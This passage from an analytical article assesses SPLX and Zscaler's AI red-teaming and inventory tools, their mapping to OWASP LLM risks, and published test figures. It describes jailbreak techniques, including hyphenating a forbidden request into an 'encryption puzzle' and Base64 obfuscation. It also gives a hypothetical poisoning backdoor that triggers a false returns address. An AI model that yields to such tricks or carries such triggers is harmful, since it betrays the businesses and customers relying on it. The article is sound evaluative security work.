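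The inventory can also include too much, such as a model from an experiment that the developers abandoned a year ago. It records the AI that the company's code refers to, which is useful but differs from the list of "every model running across the enterprise" that SPLX promised in *Introducing AI Asset Management* (2025). Zscaler's Zero Trust Exchange should be better placed to detect an employee using a public chatbot, if the company routes its staff's connections through it.

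### Adoption and upkeep of the open-source project

SplxAI created Agentic Radar's public GitHub repository on 12 February 2025. By 27 March it had 339 stars. Kamber put the number at 405 in April, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *SplxAI adds Agentic Radar to provide visibility into agentic AI workflows* (2025), and SPLX reported more than 700 stars and thousands of downloads in September.

Later star counts differ because they come from directories that copy GitHub's data at different times. The repository had 967 stars in May 2026, according to beam's *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026), and 979 on 13 June, according to MeshKore's *agentic-radar* (2026). By the autumn it had about 1,100, according to beam's *splx-ai/agentic-radar*.

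Development had stopped long before. The latest release, version 0.14.1, dates from 27 November 2025, according to depscope.dev's *agentic-radar*, and the code last changed on the same day. That was just over three weeks after Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX, and 11 weeks after Gojsalic said the open-source project would continue. Ten months later, beam showed no newer change. But the commercial platform received monthly updates until at least March 2026, according to SPLX's *Product Updates*.

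The growing number of stars is a poor measure of current use, since people rarely remove a star. Downloads are better, though they include automated installations. Around the end of April 2026, depscope.dev counted 211 downloads a week, which is few for a tool that developers are supposed to run after every code change.

The main problem for people still using Agentic Radar is that agent frameworks keep changing. If a new version of a framework defines agents differently, the scanner may miss them, and the short report could falsely reassure users. The last release also predates both OWASP's list for agentic applications and the 2026 edition of its LLM list, so its findings refer to older guidance. The Apache 2.0 licence allows others to copy and update the program. GitHub users had made 147 copies by the autumn of 2026, but many such copies are never developed further.

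## Coverage of the OWASP risks, test results and reception

SPLX's products examine an application in different ways, so together they cover more of OWASP's LLM list than any one does alone. The commercial platform follows the list's 2025 edition. According to SPLX's *Compliance*, each entry has probes attached. In SPLX's worked example, the result for system prompt leakage comes from a probe called Context Leakage. In the table below, "stated" means SPLX gives the link itself, and "inferred" means the link follows from SPLX's description of the product's functions.

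| 2025 code | Risk | Product and means | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Probe sends hostile instructions; AI Runtime Protection filters them | Inferred, though SPLX names prompt injection among the weaknesses it detects |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Probe tries to extract private data; AI Runtime Protection redacts personal data | Inferred |
| LLM03 | Supply chain | AI Asset Management lists models and MCP servers and checks them for known weaknesses | Inferred |
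| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | AI Asset Management shows which models the company uses | Inferred, weak |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Probe tests whether the chatbot reproduces hostile web code | Inferred |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Agentic Radar and AI Asset Management list each agent's tools | Inferred, partial |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Probe's Context Leakage tests; AI Runtime Protection watches for confidential passages | Stated for Probe, inferred for the guardrail |
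| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Probe questions chatbots that search documents, but does not inspect the index | Inferred, weak |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Probe checks answers against documents that the team uploads | Inferred |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | No clear match; a rule against off-topic chat might prevent some waste | None |

The match is closest for risks that show up in conversation, such as a leaked system prompt. Poisoning is harder to find through conversation. If the shop trains its model on old customer chats, an attacker could plant examples that make the chatbot give a false returns address whenever someone mentions a certain rare product. The chatbot would behave normally in every other conversation, so Probe would catch the fault only if one of its messages mentioned that product and its detector had the correct address to compare against. The inventory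 would list the model but not the planted examples, so the shop would do better to check its training data.

Excessive agency depends on an agent's permissions. If the shop's refund agent can pay out any amount, it can still do so after resisting 1,000 attempts to talk it into a false refund. Agentic Radar can show that the agent has a refund tool, but the payment system may set the limit, and Agentic Radar doesn't scan that system. *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)*, from SPLX's rival Giskard, describes a more direct approach in which probes try to make an agent use functions it isn't authorized to use.

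In *Why AI Red Teaming Matters for Enterprise Security*, a Zscaler blog post that summarises a report by the analyst firm Forrester, McCabe (2026) similarly writes that many of the most serious weaknesses are in the systems around the model, such as access controls and connections to company data. McCabe adds that testing misses these weaknesses if it only sends prompts.

### Why a mapping does not measure detection

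A probe that closely matches a risk may still miss the fault. On SPLX's compliance page, an OWASP entry is "non-compliant" if the attached probe has failed test cases, and "compliant" if the probe passes. Suppose 1% of attempts to extract the shop's system prompt succeed. If the attempts are independent, a run of 20 has an 82% chance of finding no leak (0.99 to the power of 20), while a run of 300 has only a 5% chance. The same chatbot is much more likely to be marked "compliant" after the shorter test.

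The customer's choices also affect the result. When a team starts a compliance test, SPLX preselects only the relevant probes that the team has already configured, so the test can leave out an important probe that the team hasn't set up. Customers can also write their own policies and decide which probes count towards each rule.

To measure how well Probe detects faults, someone would have to build chatbots with known faults, count how many Probe found, and count its false alarms on chatbots without faults. A listing in a public catalogue does not provide that measurement. OECD's *SPLX Platform*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, repeats that the platform maps weaknesses to the OWASP list and mentions an automated audit for a SplxAI security certificate. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, and no user had submitted an example of using this one.

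### The test of GPT-5

SPLX also used Probe to compare models. On 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, SPLX published a test comparing it with the older GPT-4o. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports more than 1,000 attacks in each of three settings: no system prompt, a basic prompt with generic safety instructions, and a prompt written by SPLX's hardening tool. Higher scores are better.

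| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 82.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.4 | 94.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

SPLX concluded that GPT-5 without a system prompt was "nearly unusable for enterprise", but that setting is a poor guide to a finished chatbot. A model without instructions has no information about its intended topic or the business's competitors, so a low score for business alignment is unsurprising. GPT-4o scored zero on that measure too. The gap between the two models in the other settings is more informative, since a business would always write some kind of prompt.

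Hardening the prompt with SPLX's tool raised GPT-5's scores for security and business alignment but lowered its safety score, and the overall score fell from 57 to 55. SPLX still wrote that hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". In the fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness, GPT-5 scored 100 before and after hardening. A plain average of the four categories would have risen from 61 to 69. If the overall score is a weighted average with fixed weights, safety must account for more than two thirds of it.

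SPLX's *Model Benchmarks* gives part of the explanation. The scores also depend on risk priorities, which SPLX set for public chatbots that do not search documents, so the scores fit the shop's document-searching chatbot less well. Customers can check individual failures by looking up the exact prompts behind each result.

One attack that worked on GPT-5 put hyphens between all the characters of a forbidden request and presented it as an encryption puzzle. SPLX reported similar weaknesses in three other models released that summer: xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. The attack is stronger evidence than an overall score because it is easy to understand and repeat.

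CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team, by contrast, had found GPT-5's safety profile to be among the strongest of any OpenAI model, in tests that included writing malware and automating fraud. Gojsalic responded that the developers had probably run a narrow set of tests "which are not industry relevant". An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about SPLX's results, said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, and was continuing to improve its safeguards.

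OpenAI did not dispute specific scores, and it and SPLX may both have been right about what they measured. A model can refuse to write malware but still discuss politics with a customer when used as a shop's chatbot. The security firm NeuralTrust also jailbroke GPT-5 that week, using a series of apparently harmless messages. This supports SPLX's claim that the model had weaknesses, but not its ranking of GPT-5 below GPT-4o.

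Some coverage made the result look more exact than it was. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reported an "89% jailbreak success rate" for GPT-5 without a system prompt, a figure that does not appear in SPLX's post. The number is probably 100 minus the overall score of 11, which would be a mistake, because that score is weighted and also covers other behavior, such as recommending competitors.

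### Where Zscaler's 16 minutes came from

In January 2026, three months after buying SPLX, Zscaler published a much larger set of results in its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026). The report covers about 222,000 attacks in more than 25 corporate environments. About 199,000 of the attacks ran without a technical error. Every AI system had at least one critical vulnerability. The median time to a system's first critical failure was 16 minutes, and 90% of systems failed within 1 hour 27 minutes. The fastest failure took one second.

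Probe very likely produced these figures, although Zscaler credits only "Zscaler red teaming". The results cover Probe's four standard categories plus custom tests. The attack strategies include "one-shot", "multi-shot", "tree of attack" and "delayed attack", and the alterations to messages include Base64 and StringJoin, SPLX's name for the hyphen trick. In a briefing for executives in Australia and New Zealand, Zscaler attributed the same figures to simulations by "ethical hackers". Its staff may have run the tests with Probe, which would fit both accounts.

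The figures are less alarming than they first appear. The number of attacks works out at up to 8,900 per environment, and a system that withstood 99.9% of that many attacks would still almost certainly fail at least once. The time to the first failure also depends on how fast the tool sends messages and which probes it runs first. In its press release, Zscaler described the systems as "compromised", but the probes with the highest failure rates were for bias (49%) and off-topic answers (47%), compared with 33% for privacy violations. Zscaler does not define a critical failure, so it is unclear how many of the systems would have given an attacker anything of value.

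Zscaler also concluded that the simplest attacks work best, because one-shot attacks succeeded 60% of the time, more than any other strategy. However, its chart gives the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight strategies, which would add up to almost 1.1 million attacks, nearly five times the stated total. The number probably belongs to one-shot attacks alone, in which case the other sample sizes are unknown. The strategies may also have been tested with different probes, and it is easier to draw a chatbot off topic than to get private data from it.

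CIO Dive correctly reported the 16 minutes as a median. In July, Underhill (2026) presented it as a minimum, writing in *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* that AI had exploited companies' weaknesses "in as little as 16 minutes". Underhill also attributed the figure to a different Zscaler exercise, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI spent 90 days looking for weaknesses across companies' networks. The January figures came from attacks on the companies' own AI systems.

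### Customers, users and analysts

Customers' public praise for SPLX gives little detail. In SPLX's July 2025 announcement, Michael Mosaad, a cybersecurity partner at Deloitte, endorsed the company, saying that its testing would help Deloitte "accelerate innovation" across its business. He did not say how many applications Deloitte had tested, what it found or which rival products it had considered.

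User reviews contain more criticism, but there are few of them. On Gartner's review site, the *SplxAI* listing has one review, with five stars out of five, and the *Zscaler AI Red Teaming* listing averages 4.4 from 14 ratings. A security manager at a software company used the product to prepare internal AI assistants for release and called the results "eye-opening". The manager liked being able to adapt the probes to the business, but found the advice on fixing problems too general and the pricing unclear.

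Another reviewer, a forensic analyst, gave five stars but warned of a "high rate of hallucinations" and advised caution about the results. This fits the concern about false alarms from Probe's automated detectors, though the reviewer gave no examples. Some reviews may not be about SPLX's technology. A system engineer at a bank wrote in mid-March 2026 that the bank had used the product for about six months, which would mean it started before Zscaler bought SPLX. The engineer also praised the product for showing staff's web use, which Probe does not do.

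Forrester mentioned SPLX in its report on AI red teaming. Enkrypt AI (2025), a competitor, announced its own inclusion in what appears to be the same report, so the mention does not mean that Forrester judged SPLX to be better. Zscaler's accounts of Forrester's advice conflict. On its download page for the report, Zscaler lists replacing human-led testing with automated testing as a benefit. According to McCabe, Forrester concluded that the best programmes combine the two, because automated prompts often lack context and human testers cannot keep up with frequent changes. McCabe's account is more credible because it describes a limit of the product that Zscaler sells.

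None of these customers, reviewers or analysts tested SPLX's tools and a rival's on the same application. CyberSecTools, a product directory, compares Zscaler's SPLX red teaming with Mindgard's competing product, but only by their descriptions and intended buyers. A buyer therefore cannot tell from this material which tool would find more faults, or whether SPLX's guardrails would block more attacks than another company's.

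### Growth claims and views of the sale

SPLX made three claims about its commercial success in July 2025, all for the second quarter of that year:

| Claim | What SPLX left undefined |
|---|---|
| 160% growth over the previous quarter | What grew, and from what starting point |
| Five new Fortune 500 customers | Who they were, what they paid, and whether they used the product widely or in one department |
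| A 100% success rate in trials | How many trials there were, which rivals took part, and whether success meant finding weaknesses or winning a contract |

The third claim sounds the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. It covers "bake-offs", in which a buyer compares several products, and "champion-led" trials, in which SPLX would have had an advantage because someone at the customer already supported the purchase. Winning three out of three champion-led trials would mean much less than winning 50 out of 50 open competitions.

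DNV's venture arm invested in SPLX's March 2025 funding round. DNV quoted Nermina Ek, the partner behind the investment, praising an "impressive solution" that had spread rapidly to Fortune 500 companies. Ek would have seen more of SPLX's accounts than the public could, but DNV stood to gain from the company's success. When Zscaler bought SPLX that autumn, DNV welcomed the sale as a milestone.

McCabe reports that Forrester advises testing the whole application rather than just the prompts, which is the clearest argument for the purchase. SPLX could find weaknesses in a chatbot's behaviour, while Zscaler already controlled which users and programs could reach a company's data. Zscaler could also sell the tests to its existing customers. One of them, a security manager who reviewed the product on Gartner's site, wrote that their company was already satisfied with Zscaler's other services.

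Zscaler quickly linked Probe to its own AI firewall, but the same security manager, writing in March 2026, still wanted better connections to other products. Forrester's warning about prompt testing also applies to Probe under Zscaler's ownership. Zscaler can restrict what an agent reaches over the network, but the shop still has to decide how large a refund its agent may issue.
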